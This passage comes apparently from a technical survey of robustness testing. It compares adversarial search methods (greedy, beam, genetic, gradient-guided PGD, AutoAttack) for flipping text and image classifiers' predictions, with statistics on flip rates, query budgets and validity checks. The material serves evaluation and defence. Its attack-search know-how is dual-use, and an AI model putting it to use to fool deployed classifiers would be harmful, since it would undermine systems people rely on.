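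*Greedy* search tries every substitute at every position, keeps the best change, and repeats the process on the changed text. The number of model runs grows with the square of the text's length. A version that needs fewer runs first ranks the words, for example by how much deleting each one lowers the probability of the original prediction. It then replaces words in that order, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the length. MORPHEUS needs even fewer because it skips the ranking and takes the words in the order they appear.

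*Beam* search keeps the best b candidates in each round instead of one. It can therefore keep a change that looks second-best at first but combines well with a later one. The search can take a lot of compute. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) used 16 beams with 16 candidates each for up to 512 steps, which allows about 131,000 candidates for one text.

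Genetic algorithms keep a population of altered texts, 60 in the version that Yoo and colleagues tested. In each generation, the program combines pairs of texts, preferring those with high scores, and then replaces one randomly chosen word in each result with its most damaging substitute. Particle swarm optimisation is a related method in which the program also changes each text by drawing on that text's best earlier version and on the best one in the whole population.

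*Gradient-guided* search needs access to the model's internals. The gradient of the loss shows how a slight change in each part of the input would affect the loss, so a single calculation gives information about every word or pixel. In tests on a detector of web attacks, *WADBERT* (2026) reports that a gradient-guided search needed an average of 6.9 queries on one dataset and 56.7 on another. The paper also notes that these counts are not comparable with those of searches that use only the model's outputs, because each gradient-guided query provides much more information.

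At the other extreme, some models return only a label. There is then no gradual score to climb, and searches generally need many more queries. *PivotAttack* (2026) addresses this case. Among the possible substitutes for a word, it selects the one that leaves the text closest in meaning to the original. It also limits how much of the text may change, with the threshold

$$h = \min\left(h_{\max},\; h_{\text{base}} + \frac{B_{\text{rm}}}{L}\right)$$

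where $B_{\text{rm}}$ is the number of queries left and L is the length of the text. The limit tightens as the budget runs down. That may make sense for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, but for a tester it is awkward, because S(x) then depends on the budget and on how the search has gone so far.

### A benchmark under equal conditions

To compare search methods fairly, Yoo and colleagues held everything else constant. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network, on Yelp reviews, film reviews and a natural language inference dataset. They defined three versions of S(x), which took substitute words from word vectors or from one of two dictionaries, WordNet and HowNet, and they compared search methods within the same version. The results below are for BERT with WordNet synonyms. Success is the share of attacked inputs whose prediction the search flipped, and the query counts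 are averages over those successes.

| Search method | Yelp: success (%) | Yelp: queries | Film reviews: success (%) | Film reviews: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.9 | 118 | 53.4 | 24 |
| Words ranked by gradient | 53.7 | 94 | 53.4 | 24 |
| Words ranked by deletion | 54.3 | 238 | 54.0 | 40 |
| Greedy | 63.2 | 1,480 | 59.4 | 69 |
| Beam, b = 8 | 67.3 | 9,674 | 65.8 | 303 |
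| Genetic algorithm | 62.1 | 8,257 | 65.6 | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9 | 28,971 | 65.4 | 2,078 |

On short film reviews, beam search did as well as any other method and used fairly few queries. On the much longer Yelp reviews, particle swarm optimisation flipped clearly more predictions but used three times as many queries as beam search. Across all the tests except one outlier, particle swarm optimisation used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search for a 1.2% gain in success. The genetic algorithm usually used more queries than beam search and did better in only one scenario.

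How much ranking the words helps depends partly on the source of the substitutes. With the WordNet synonyms used in this table, a random order does almost as well as ranking and needs fewer queries. With substitutes from HowNet, ranking by deletion flipped the prediction for 91.9% of Yelp reviews, compared with 72.3% for a random order.

Yoo and colleagues also recorded the success rate at every budget up to 20,000 queries per review on Yelp and 3,000 on the other datasets. On both review datasets, the methods that rank words had higher success rates at small budgets, while greedy and beam search did better at larger ones. On the shorter inference examples, ranking the words first used up queries without giving those methods an advantage. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranked search when texts are long or time is limited, and beam search or particle swarm optimisation otherwise.

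The definition of S(x) affected the share of predictions flipped more than the search method did. On Yelp, greedy search flipped 39.5% of BERT's predictions with substitutes from word vectors, 63.2% with WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet. The gap between the best and worst substitute sources was 54 points, compared with 21 between the best and worst search methods in the table. A tester with limited time should probably spend it deciding what belongs in S(x).

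Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, replied that the benchmark could not be used to distinguish good searches from mediocre ones. They chose substitutes by a simple nearest-neighbour rule, without querying the target model, and still had substantial success with about a tenth of the queries. When they removed the constraints, nearly every attack succeeded. They concluded that the tasks were too easy and the constraints too strict for useful research on search. The maker of a fixed test set also chooses words without querying the model, so the rule's success suggests that adaptivity isn't always responsible for the flips a search finds.

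### Finding flips with fewer queries

More recent work has tried to use fewer queries while still flipping as many predictions. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, focus on how to find the most influential word. Deleting each word in turn from a 215-word film review, the average length in the IMDB dataset, takes 215 queries before the search has changed anything. An earlier method, BinarySelect, deletes half of the text at a time, keeps the half that mattered more, and halves it again. This takes about 16 queries but can miss an important word in the half it discards. The paper's hybrid method splits the text into sections, or into sentences, and switches to single words once a section is shorter than 10% of the text.

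The paper's headline figure is a reduction of up to 25.82% in queries with no loss of success. Its example, a drop from 484 queries to 362 on the DistilBERT model, uses BinarySelect as the baseline. Ordinary word-by-word deletion took 425 queries, so the new method used 15% fewer. Results for other models were mixed. On IMDB, splitting by sentence reduced queries by 28% on GPT-2 but not at all on Llama 3, the most recent of the six models. On Yelp reviews, one version of the sentence method reduced queries on DeBERTa from 462 to 403, while another raised them to 639.

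Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, did most of the work in a preparation phase. They ran a conventional search on many film reviews, recorded which word substitutions flipped the predicted sentiment, and scored each one. They stored these in a dictionary with separate entries for positive and negative texts. To attack a new review, the program applies the highest-scoring substitutions one after another and stops when the prediction flips or after 30 attempts. It succeeded 99.7% of the time with an average of 27.5 queries, 30% fewer than the closest competitor.

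That count leaves out the preparation, which Enhos and colleagues put at up to an hour on one high-end graphics processor for about 250,000 scored word pairs. Whether the method saves work overall depends on how many inputs the tester wants to search. The method also has features of both kinds of test, because it works through a prepared list of changes and uses the model's responses mainly to decide when to stop.

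### When to stop

Once a search has found a flip, further queries on that input can't change whether it counts as flipped, so it makes sense to stop. Some popular software doesn't. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that three widely used libraries for attacking image classifiers run every step of the budget without checking whether the image has already fooled the model. In their own tests on 12 models, the median number of steps to fool a model was two or three, out of an allowance of 1,000. (Stopping early does affect what the saved examples and query counts can tell us.)

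It is harder to know when to abandon a search that has found nothing. Here Doldo and colleagues found an exact rule for projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard gradient-guided search on images. PGD looks for a small change δ to an image x, with no pixel moving by more than ε. It starts from δ = 0 and repeats

$$\delta^{(i+1)} = \mathcal{P}\left(\delta^{(i)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta^{(i)}), y)\right)\right)$$

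Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and $\mathcal{P}$ pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond ε. Because each new δ depends only on the one before, a search that returns to a δ it has already visited will repeat the same sequence forever. It has already checked every point in that sequence for a flip, so it stops at the first repeated δ. To detect repeats, the program stores a short code (a hash) for each δ instead of the whole image.

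The search often returns to points it has already tried on images where the attack fails. Typically, the nearest change that flips the prediction lies just outside the permitted range, and the search alternates between two points on the range's boundary, one on each side of that change.

The rule gave exactly the same robust accuracy as full-length PGD on all 12 models, all trained to resist such attacks. It cut the number of steps by 42% to 92% on five models for ImageNet, a large photo dataset, and by 46% to 96% on three models for CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset. On CIFAR-100, it cut steps by over 95% on two models and by under 2% on two others, where the search rarely repeated itself within 1,000 steps. Checking for repeats made those two runs up to 2% slower.

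We can separate the effects of the two kinds of early stopping using the figures for one ImageNet model, ConvNeXt-L. It classified about 38,700 of the 50,000 images correctly, so searching for 1,000 steps on each would have taken 38.7 million steps. Stopping at the first flip reduces this to 29.1 million, and stopping at a repeat reduces it to 2.7 million. The second rule saves much more because most of the steps in testing a robust model come from searches that fail.

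The guarantee holds only when the current point alone determines each step, so it doesn't cover genetic algorithms or other methods with random steps. A greedy text search that changes each word at most once can't loop, and it ends when it has no words left to change. For other searches, testers set a limit, such as the 30 substitutions used by Enhos and colleagues, but this may stop a search that was about to succeed.

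### What a search returns

A successful search produces a *witness*, an allowed change that flips the prediction. Anyone with access to the model can confirm it by running the model on the original and changed inputs. The witness may not be the smallest or most natural change that flips the prediction, and searches can easily find unfair changes.

Studies also report the average number of queries a search uses, but they calculate it in different ways. Yoo et al. and Belde et al. average over successful searches only, which leaves out the searches that used the most queries. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* counts steps instead of queries and records each failed search as 512 steps, the maximum allowed, so raising the maximum would raise its average.

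The size of the edit depends on the search as well as the model. On Yelp reviews that every method in their benchmark flipped, Yoo and colleagues found that, using substitutes from word vectors, greedy search changed 3.4% of the words, while replacing words in random order changed 8.2%. Even the smaller figure is only an upper limit on the smallest edit that would have worked. To remove unnecessary changes after a flip, Enhos and colleagues try restoring each original word and keep it if the prediction stays flipped.

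A tester who runs several searches on each input can report two success rates. Lan and colleagues report both the share of inputs that at least one final candidate flips and the share of all final candidates that cause a flip. The second is not the average flip rate A, because the searches selected those candidates for their effect on a model.

### Why finding no flip does not prove robustness

The share of inputs that a search flips is a lower bound on W, provided that the changes belong in S(x) and the flips aren't just variation between runs. Robust accuracy measured by a search is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. How far these bounds are from the true values is usually unknown. In the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues, with substitutes from word vectors, replacing words in random order flipped 30% of BERT's predictions on Yelp. Particle swarm optimisation flipped 47% with the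 same model and the same S(x). Random order was one of the searches that took the least computation and particle swarm optimisation took the most. Running only the random-order search would have missed more than a third of the flips that particle swarm optimisation found.

A search can fail because the method doesn't suit the model. Gradient-guided searches fail when a model's gradients are close to zero or point in unhelpful directions, even if nearby inputs would flip the prediction. Carlini and colleagues call this gradient masking. They treat it as a warning sign when a search without gradients finds flips on inputs where the gradient-guided one found none. Many searches also fail on models with random behaviour, because a single run gives an unreliable score. Repeating each step several times and averaging the scores fixes this.

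A search method with a stronger reputation doesn't always find more flips. Doldo and colleagues compared plain PGD with Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size and which its inventors had presented as stronger. On one CIFAR-100 model, plain PGD found more flips, with robust accuracy at 45.0% compared with 56.5% under Auto-PGD. On another model, Auto-PGD found slightly more. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to run several different methods and count an input as robust only if none of them flips the prediction.

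A search can also get stuck. Suppose two changes to a sentence together flip the prediction, but each alone makes the model more confident in its original answer. A greedy search rejects both and never tries the pair. Wider beams, restarts from random points and the second pass in MORPHEUS all reduce this risk. Restarts don't always add much. When Doldo and colleagues restarted PGD from a random point after each repeat, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points on seven models.

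Finally, the budget may be too small. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* found that models could look misleadingly robust under smaller budgets than its own. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the success rate rises. If it does, the original search stopped too early. They also recommend trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred inputs, and running the search with no limit on the size of the change. The unlimited search should succeed every time, so a failure points to a fault in the search itself.

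These checks can expose a bad search, but a search that passes them may still miss a flip. Only an exhaustive search or a mathematical proof about the model can rule one out. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues judged that such proofs were mostly practical only for networks designed with them in mind, and even then the proofs covered specific inputs, not new ones. Without an exhaustive search or a proof, a negative result should come with the search method, S(x) and the query budget, since "no flip in 500 queries of beam search" is a much weaker claim than "no flip exists".

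## What each method estimates and what it costs

### The share of changes that flip an input

For an input x, let S(x) be the set of allowed changes and p(x) the share of them that flip the prediction. If 15 of 300 substitute names change a screener's decision on a CV, p(x) is 5% for that CV. When some changes are more likely than others, p(x) is the probability that a change drawn at random from S(x) flips the prediction. Assume for now that every change in S(x) is fair and that the model is deterministic (it always gives the same answer to the same input).

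One random change to x flips the prediction with probability p(x), so the average flip rate is the mean of p(x) over inputs:

$$A = \mathbb{E}_x[p(x)]$$

A random change leaves the prediction alone with probability 1 − p(x), and k independent random changes all do so with probability $(1-p(x))^k$. The expected worst-of-k score is therefore

$$W_k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1-(1-p(x))^k\right]$$

With one variant this is simply A. (If the k variants of an input are all different, the score is slightly higher, and it equals the true worst case once they cover the whole of S(x).) Finally, at least one allowed change flips x exactly when p(x) is above zero, so the worst-case flip rate is

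$$W = P_x\big(p(x) > 0\big)$$

If any perturbation in a fixed set flips the model's answer on x, p(x) is above zero. So on a given set of inputs, worst of k is a lower bound on W, as is search success. If the model's answers vary randomly between runs, either score can exceed W.

The average alone puts only loose limits on the worst of k. A bit of algebra gives

$$A \;\le\; W_k \;\le\; 1-(1-A)^k$$

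The score is at its lower limit when p(x) is either 0 or 1 for every input, and at its upper limit when p(x) is the same for every input.

### Two models with the same average

Model 1 has p(x) = 5% on every input. Model 2 has p(x) = 100% on 5% of inputs and 0% on the rest. In the CV example, one in 20 substitute names would change Model 1's decision on any candidate. For Model 2, no substitute name would change the decision for 95% of candidates, and every substitute would change it for the other 5%.

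| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 5% | 5% |
| Worst of 10 random variants | 40.1% | 5% |
| Worst of 50 random variants | 92.3% | 5% |
| True worst case | 100% | 5% |

A test with one variant per input can't distinguish these models, however many inputs it has. Two variants per input are enough, since the worst of two, $W_2$, is 9.75% for Model 1 and 5% for Model 2. Because $W_2 = 2A - \mathbb{E}[p(x)^2]$, the variance of p(x) across inputs can be calculated from A and $W_2$.

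A tester who has run k different random variants of each input can also work out the worst of any smaller number j without running the model again. If c of the k variants flipped the input, its contribution to the worst of j is

$$1 - \binom{k-c}{j}\Big/\binom{k}{j}$$

For example, an input that two of ten variants flipped contributes 0.78 to the worst of five. Plotting this score for j from 1 to k shows whether it is still rising at k. A rising curve means the true worst case is higher than the worst of k, but a flat one doesn't prove that the tester has found the worst case. An input with a p(x) of 0.1% has a 95% chance of producing no flips in 50 random variants, and the data then look the same as for an input with a p(x) of zero.

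The number of variants can also change which model looks better. Of the two screeners from the start, one changed its decision on four of 100 CVs under all 50 substitute names, and the other changed its decision on every CV, but under only one name each. With k different names drawn at random, the first screener scores 4% whatever k is, and the second scores 2k%. The second therefore looks better with one name, ties with two, and looks worse with three or more.

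### What the runs cost

Consider a random search that stops at the first flip or after B queries. It makes its first query for certain, and it makes query j + 1 only if the first j all failed, which has probability $(1-p)^j$. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of queries for an input with flip share p:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{B-1}(1-p)^j = \frac{1-(1-p)^B}{p}$$

If p is zero, every term in the sum is 1 and the search uses all B queries. With a budget of 50, the search averages 18.5 queries per input on Model 1. On Model 2, it uses one query for 5% of the inputs and 50 for the other 95%, an average of 47.6.

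The search makes more queries when fewer inputs can be flipped. Over 1,000 inputs, it makes about 18,500 queries on Model 1 and flips 923 inputs, or 20 queries per flip. On Model 2, it makes 47,550 queries and flips 50 inputs, or 951 queries per flip. Almost all of the queries on Model 2 go to inputs that no allowed change can flip.

Published query counts for adaptive searches follow the same pattern. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, counted the queries used by AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks on image classifiers. AutoAttack tries each attack only on images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. With a limit on how much any pixel could change, it used an average of 192 queries per image to reduce one model's robust accuracy to zero, and 6,691 on another model, which kept a robust accuracy of 67.8%. Across all the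 models tested, the average number of queries rises almost linearly with robust accuracy. This implies almost 10,000 queries for an image on which every attack fails and about 200 for any other image.

A fixed set with k variants needs k runs per input on every model, plus one on the original, which a search also needs. With 50 variants and 1,000 inputs, the variants take 50,000 runs for each model. Random search with a budget of 50 has the same chance of flipping each input as the worst of 50 random variants, so a tester who only wants the worst of 50 can stop at the first flip and get the same score with fewer runs. This saves about 31,500 runs on Model 1 but only 2,450 on Model 2. Completing the set also gives an estimate of p(x) for every input, and therefore the average flip rate.

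The cost of making the variants matters as well. Let $c_v$ be the cost of producing and checking one variant and $c_r$ the cost of one run. For M models and n inputs, and leaving out the runs on the originals, the totals are

$$\text{fixed set: } nk\,c_v + Mnk\,c_r \qquad\qquad \text{search: } Mnq\,(c_v + c_r)$$

where q is the average number of queries per input. The fixed set's first term doesn't grow with the number of models. Ten models like Model 2 can share the same 50,000 variants, while ten separate searches would produce 475,500. If a program swaps one name for another, $c_v$ is close to zero and this hardly matters. It matters a lot if a language model rewrites each passage or a person reads it. A tester can cut the cost of search by checking only the changes that caused flips, but then has to restart the search whenever a change turns out to be unfair.

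To estimate only the average flip rate, a tester needs far fewer runs. The variance of the estimate from n inputs with k variants each is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p(x))}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{nk}$$

and extra variants reduce only the second term. With 1,000 inputs and one variant each, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points for either model. Raising the number of variants to 50 cuts it to 0.10 points for Model 1 and leaves it at 0.69 for Model 2, where all variants of an input give the same result. When more inputs are available, it is better to spend the runs on new inputs with one variant each.

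The number of queries an adaptive search needs depends on how the model's scores respond to partial changes, and p(x) is a poor guide to that. Suppose a sentence has ten words with one alternative form each, and the prediction flips only when all ten change. There are 1,023 altered versions, so p(x) is about 0.1% and uncapped random search needs 1,023 queries on average. A greedy search that goes through the words in order needs ten, provided each new change raises the loss. If no change raises the loss on its own, the greedy search gets stuck at the original sentence. With the same number of queries, an adaptive search can therefore find far more flips than a random one, or far fewer.

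### Why a stopped search does not give the average flip rate

It is tempting to use query counts to estimate how common flips are. If a random search finds its first flip on query N, the obvious estimate of p(x) is 1/N. This estimate is too high on average. With no limit on queries, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{p(1-p)^{n-1}}{n} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

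which is 0.158 when p is 0.05, over three times the true value. The error comes from the lucky searches. A flip on the first query counts as 100% and one on the second as 50%, and an unlucky search can't go below zero to balance them. A limit of 50 queries, with failed searches counted as zero, barely helps, since the average is still 0.157.

Dividing all the flips by all the queries gives the correct 5% for Model 1 but only 0.1% for Model 2 (50 flips in 47,550 queries). Inputs that are harder to flip use more queries and so get more weight, which makes the ratio too low whenever p(x) varies between inputs. Averaging 1/N is right for Model 2, because each search either succeeds on the first query or never does. A tester who doesn't know how p(x) varies can't tell which estimate to trust.

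In random search, the share of inputs that flip on the first query is an unbiased estimate of A, equivalent to using a fixed set with one variant per input. To use more of the data, the tester can continue to the second flip and estimate p(x) as 1/(N − 1), where N is now the number of queries up to and including the second flip. If the budget B runs out first, the estimate is the number of flips so far divided by B. This estimate is also unbiased, but continuing to the second flip loses much of the benefit of stopping early. For p = 5% with no cap, the second flip takes 40 queries on average, compared with 20 for the first.

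In an adaptive search, even the first query may not be a random draw from S(x), and later queries depend on earlier responses. A tester who knows the probability of each choice can correct for choosing changes unevenly. Suppose 30 of 300 substitute names look likely to affect a screener, and the tester draws from these 30 half of the time and from the other 270 the other half. If 12 of the 30 names and three of the 270 flip the decision, p(x) is 15/300, or 5%, but about 21% of the draws will flip it. The tester corrects for this by weighting each draw by the name's probability under even sampling divided by its actual probability. Flips from the group of 30 get a weight of 0.2 and other flips get 1.8, which brings the weighted average to 5%.

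Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used these weights to test simulated agents that drove a car or kept a humanoid body standing. They looked for starting situations that led to a crash or a fall. The statistics are the same for these failures as for flips. They trained a failure predictor on data from earlier, weaker versions of the agent. To find one failure, they repeatedly drew a batch of situations and ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they drew situations at random, kept the riskier ones with higher probability, and weighted the results to correct for this.

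A typical humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes (runs of the simulation). The guided search found a failure after about 33 episodes. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 15,000 episodes with guided sampling and 510,000 with random sampling. Choosing hard cases helped with both tasks, but even with guidance, estimating the rate took hundreds of times as many episodes as finding one failure.

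The weights work only if every change that can cause a flip has some chance of being drawn. A greedy search never tries most of the combinations, so it doesn't meet this condition, and no weighting of its results can recover A. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if their predictor rates some dangerous situations as safe, the estimate becomes erratic and, with a limited number of episodes, will often be too low. Their method also relies on weaker agents failing in ways similar to the final agent.

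### What finding no flips rules out

If n random draws from S(x) produce no flips, p(x) is probably small, and we can work out how small. The chance of no flips is $(1-p)^n$. Values of p for which this chance is below 5% are hard to reconcile with the result, so the upper limit at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Fifty draws without a flip are compatible with any p(x) up to about 6%, which includes Model 1's 5%. A limit of 1% takes 300 draws. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such trials, warns against concluding from zero events that a drug doesn't cause the effect, and advises asking how thoroughly the trial looked for it.

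The limit depends on what n counts. Draws from one input's S(x) limit p(x) for that input. One draw for each of 3,000 inputs limits the average flip rate, so no flips means that A is below 0.1%. The worst case would still be 100% if every input had a p(x) of 0.05%. If the 3,000 draws are ten variants for each of 300 inputs, the safe limit on A is 3/300, or 1%, because the nine extra variants of each input might add no information, as in Model 2.

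Random testing requires a very large number of tests when flips are rare. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. After a million random tests without a failure, the rule of three (3/n) would put the upper limit on the failure rate at three in a million, 3,000 times the actual rate. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure. They note that a few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate an average, but that sampling can't measure the worst case in this way.

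Uesato and colleagues give the example of a company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of driving without a fault. To show that its car crashes less than once per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive at least that far, and by the rule of three it would need 300 million miles without a crash for 95% confidence. Uesato and colleagues had the same difficulty on a smaller scale when they used random testing to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. 36 of the versions never failed, so they had no basis for ranking them.

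The rule of three needs random draws, so it doesn't apply to an adaptive search that finds nothing. 500 queries of beam search may all have explored the same few changes, so finding no flip doesn't show that p(x) is below 3/500. The search may still be better evidence than 500 random draws that no flip exists, particularly if it has found flips in similar models. A tester who also wants a confidence limit can add some random draws, which take little compute compared with the search.

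### Robust accuracy at different sizes of change

So far S(x) has been fixed, but many kinds of change come in different sizes. A tester might allow one altered word or five, or a small or large change to each pixel. Let ε be the largest size allowed. Raising ε only adds changes to S(x), so robust accuracy can fall but not rise. Swapping one name for another has no natural size, so robust accuracy can't be plotted against ε for that feature.

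For an input that the model originally gets right, let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the answer wrong, and set d(x) to zero if the answer is already wrong. Robust accuracy as a function of ε is then

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = P_x\big(d(x) > \varepsilon\big)$$

At ε = 0 the curve gives ordinary accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting it and explain that the computation needed depends on the type of search. A *minimum-norm* search looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so the tester can run it once per input and sort the results by size to get the whole curve. A search with a fixed size limit gives one point, so the tester has to repeat it for each value of ε. The curve can also reveal a faulty search, because some shapes are impossible. For instance, if each pixel can change by half of the full brightness range, any picture can become solid grey, so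 no model can do better than guessing.

Two models' curves can cross, so which model is more robust can depend on ε. Scionis and colleagues found such a pair among CIFAR-10 models. Under AutoAttack, with changes limited to a straight-line distance of 0.5, the usual limit for this dataset, one model had a robust accuracy of 71.1% and the other 58.9%. At larger distances the second model was more robust, and its average over the full range of sizes was very slightly higher.

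*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) criticises scoring models at a single size of change. It discusses two measures that are close to p(x). One is the probability that a model's answer stays correct under a random change, and the other, *adversarial sparsity*, is the share of changes up to a given size that do not fool the model. Guo and colleagues object that both are normally calculated at one size, and that estimating the probability by random sampling takes a lot of computation when inputs have many dimensions. They instead average the model's lowest confidence in the right answer at each size over a range of sizes. This distinguishes between weak defences whose robust accuracy is close to zero, but the result is no longer a share of inputs and is harder to interpret.

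### A search ensemble with a fixed query budget

The study by Scionis and colleagues combines the curve with explicit control over computation. They attacked 30 image classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. They measured the size of a change using four *norms*: the number of altered values (ℓ0), the total of the alterations (ℓ1), straight-line distance (ℓ2), and the largest alteration to any one value (ℓ∞). The attacks changed pixels in general, so the results concern how to search and how to rank models, not any single feature.

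They started with a pool of seven minimum-norm search methods, which they also ran from random starting points and with particular wrong answers as targets. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries, counting every forward or backward pass through the model as one. For each image, the smallest successful change from any run in the pool gives the best available estimate of d(x). They call the resulting curve the attack frontier. A combination of searches that uses fewer queries scores 100% if it matches the frontier everywhere, and its score falls as the area between its curve and the frontier grows.

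Running the whole pool on every new model would be too expensive, so they chose how many queries to give each method. The procedure starts with no queries for any method. At each step it looks at every permitted increase and makes the one with the highest

$$\frac{\text{gain in average score}}{\text{extra queries}}$$

and continues until it has spent the total budget or no increase helps. They recorded the allocation at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger allocation extends the one before, so a tester can start with the smallest and add to it later. The procedure used 17 of the models, and the other 13 served as a test of whether the allocation worked on new ones. It did, with average scores on the two groups within 0.4 percentage points of each other.

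Allowing three times as many queries raised the average score on the 13 new models from 97.8% to 98.9% for ℓ1, from 98.8% to 99.6% for ℓ2, and from 99.3% to 99.6% for ℓ∞. Over the whole curve, the largest allocation matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models for ℓ1, on 12 for ℓ2 and on 10 for ℓ∞. At the single size that benchmarks normally use, the 12,000-query allocation matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13 models for ℓ∞, although the average difference was just 0.2 points. AutoAttack also used fewer queries there, at most 6,691 per image. There is therefore little reason to switch from AutoAttack to measure one point on the ℓ∞ curve, but measuring the whole curve with AutoAttack would mean running it again at every size.

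The fixed budget makes the number of queries predictable, but weak models no longer take fewer queries than strong ones. AutoAttack needed 192 queries per image to show that one model had no robust accuracy at the standard perturbation size, while the smallest fixed budget uses 4,000 on the same model. Some of the extra queries are unavoidable, because a search for the smallest change that fools the model has to continue after finding one that works.

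Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new model with an established one. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so if the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established model's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new model without running the other 8,000. The paper shows one such case for ℓ∞. The reasoning holds for a comparison at 12,000 queries, but it doesn't establish which model is truly less robust, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound and a better search might lower it further.

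To test how much rankings depend on size, they ranked the models by AutoAttack's results at ten sizes. For ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places somewhere in the range. For ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. Some of these large shifts may matter little, because at very large sizes every model's robust accuracy approaches zero and a handful of images out of 1,000 can decide several places. For ℓ∞, they found only one pair of models whose order reversed beyond the standard size, which suggests that most changes in that ranking happen at smaller sizes.

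They propose to rank models by the area under the whole curve instead. They divide this area by that of an imaginary model that does as well on each image as the best real model in the comparison. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, this ranking was identical at all three budgets. Using the area avoids having to choose one perturbation size, but it gives every size in the range equal weight, which may not suit a tester who expects mostly small changes. It also hides where the models' curves cross, and they advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

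The choice of norm also affected the rankings. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first for ℓ∞, the norm used in its training, was in the bottom half for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. A model trained against ℓ1 changes ranked near the top for those three norms and near the bottom for ℓ∞. A single robustness ranking would therefore have to specify both the kind and the size of the change.

Someone has to run every search in the pool on the 17 reference models before the allocation exists, and the query budget doesn't include this work. The method's scores are relative to that pool, so a score of 99% means that a combination comes close to the best changes the pool found. The smallest change that would fool the model could still be much smaller. Every search in the pool uses gradients, so Scionis and colleagues caution that the method can't reliably assess models whose gradients are hidden or distorted.

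## Checking that a flip is due to the feature

The formulas for flip rates assumed that every allowed change is fair and that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Few real tests meet both conditions. A flip can have several causes other than the feature under test, and each needs its own check:

| Possible cause of the flip | Check |
|---|---|
| The edit changed the correct answer | Have people answer the changed input without seeing the original |
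| The edit changed something besides the feature | Compare the two inputs character by character, and make the same change in several ways |
| The changed input is unnatural | Mix real and changed inputs and ask people which are which |
| The scorer misread the answer | Read the raw responses, and score them by a second method |
| The model flips under any edit of that size | Make control perturbations that leave the feature alone |
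| The answer varies between identical runs | Rerun the original and the changed input |

### When the edit changes the correct answer

A model should change its prediction when the correct answer changes. Swapping one name for another rarely changes the correct answer, but automated word substitution often does. Gupta and colleagues audited five text attacks, including TextFooler, on 19 models they had trained for two tasks: natural language inference, using the MNLI dataset, and sorting news stories by topic, using AGNews. They took 100 examples from each dataset and had GPT-4 judge the correct answer for each altered text. On MNLI, three of the attacks changed the correct answer about 40% of the time on average, and a fourth did so more often. On AGNews, the rates ranged from 11% to 32%.

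Gupta and colleagues put GPT-4's error rate as a judge at 10% to 20%. At that rate, it would mark 10% to 20% of the texts as having changed answers even if no answer had changed. The lower AGNews rates may therefore be mostly judging errors, but the MNLI rates are too high for that explanation. If GPT-4's mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong labels, a measured rate of 40% would mean a true rate of roughly 29% to 35%.

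In the audit, TextFooler succeeded by the usual definition on 94.9% of the MNLI examples that a GPT-2 XL model had originally got right. Its success rate was 6% under a stricter definition, which counts a flip only if the correct answer stayed the same and a separate detector didn't identify the text as an attack. The lower figure needs careful reading because Gupta and colleagues had trained the detector on TextFooler's own output, which made it especially good at catching TextFooler.

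A detector matters for security, but a flip that it would have caught still shows that the model depends on the changed words. If TextFooler altered the correct answer on about 40% of this model's examples, its average rate, the check on answers alone would have left a success rate of at least 55%. The detector would then account for most of the fall to 6%.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, instead asked human raters whether the changes made by two synonym attacks preserved a text's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70, both well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues considered acceptable. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike",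 so the model's switch from positive to negative seems reasonable.

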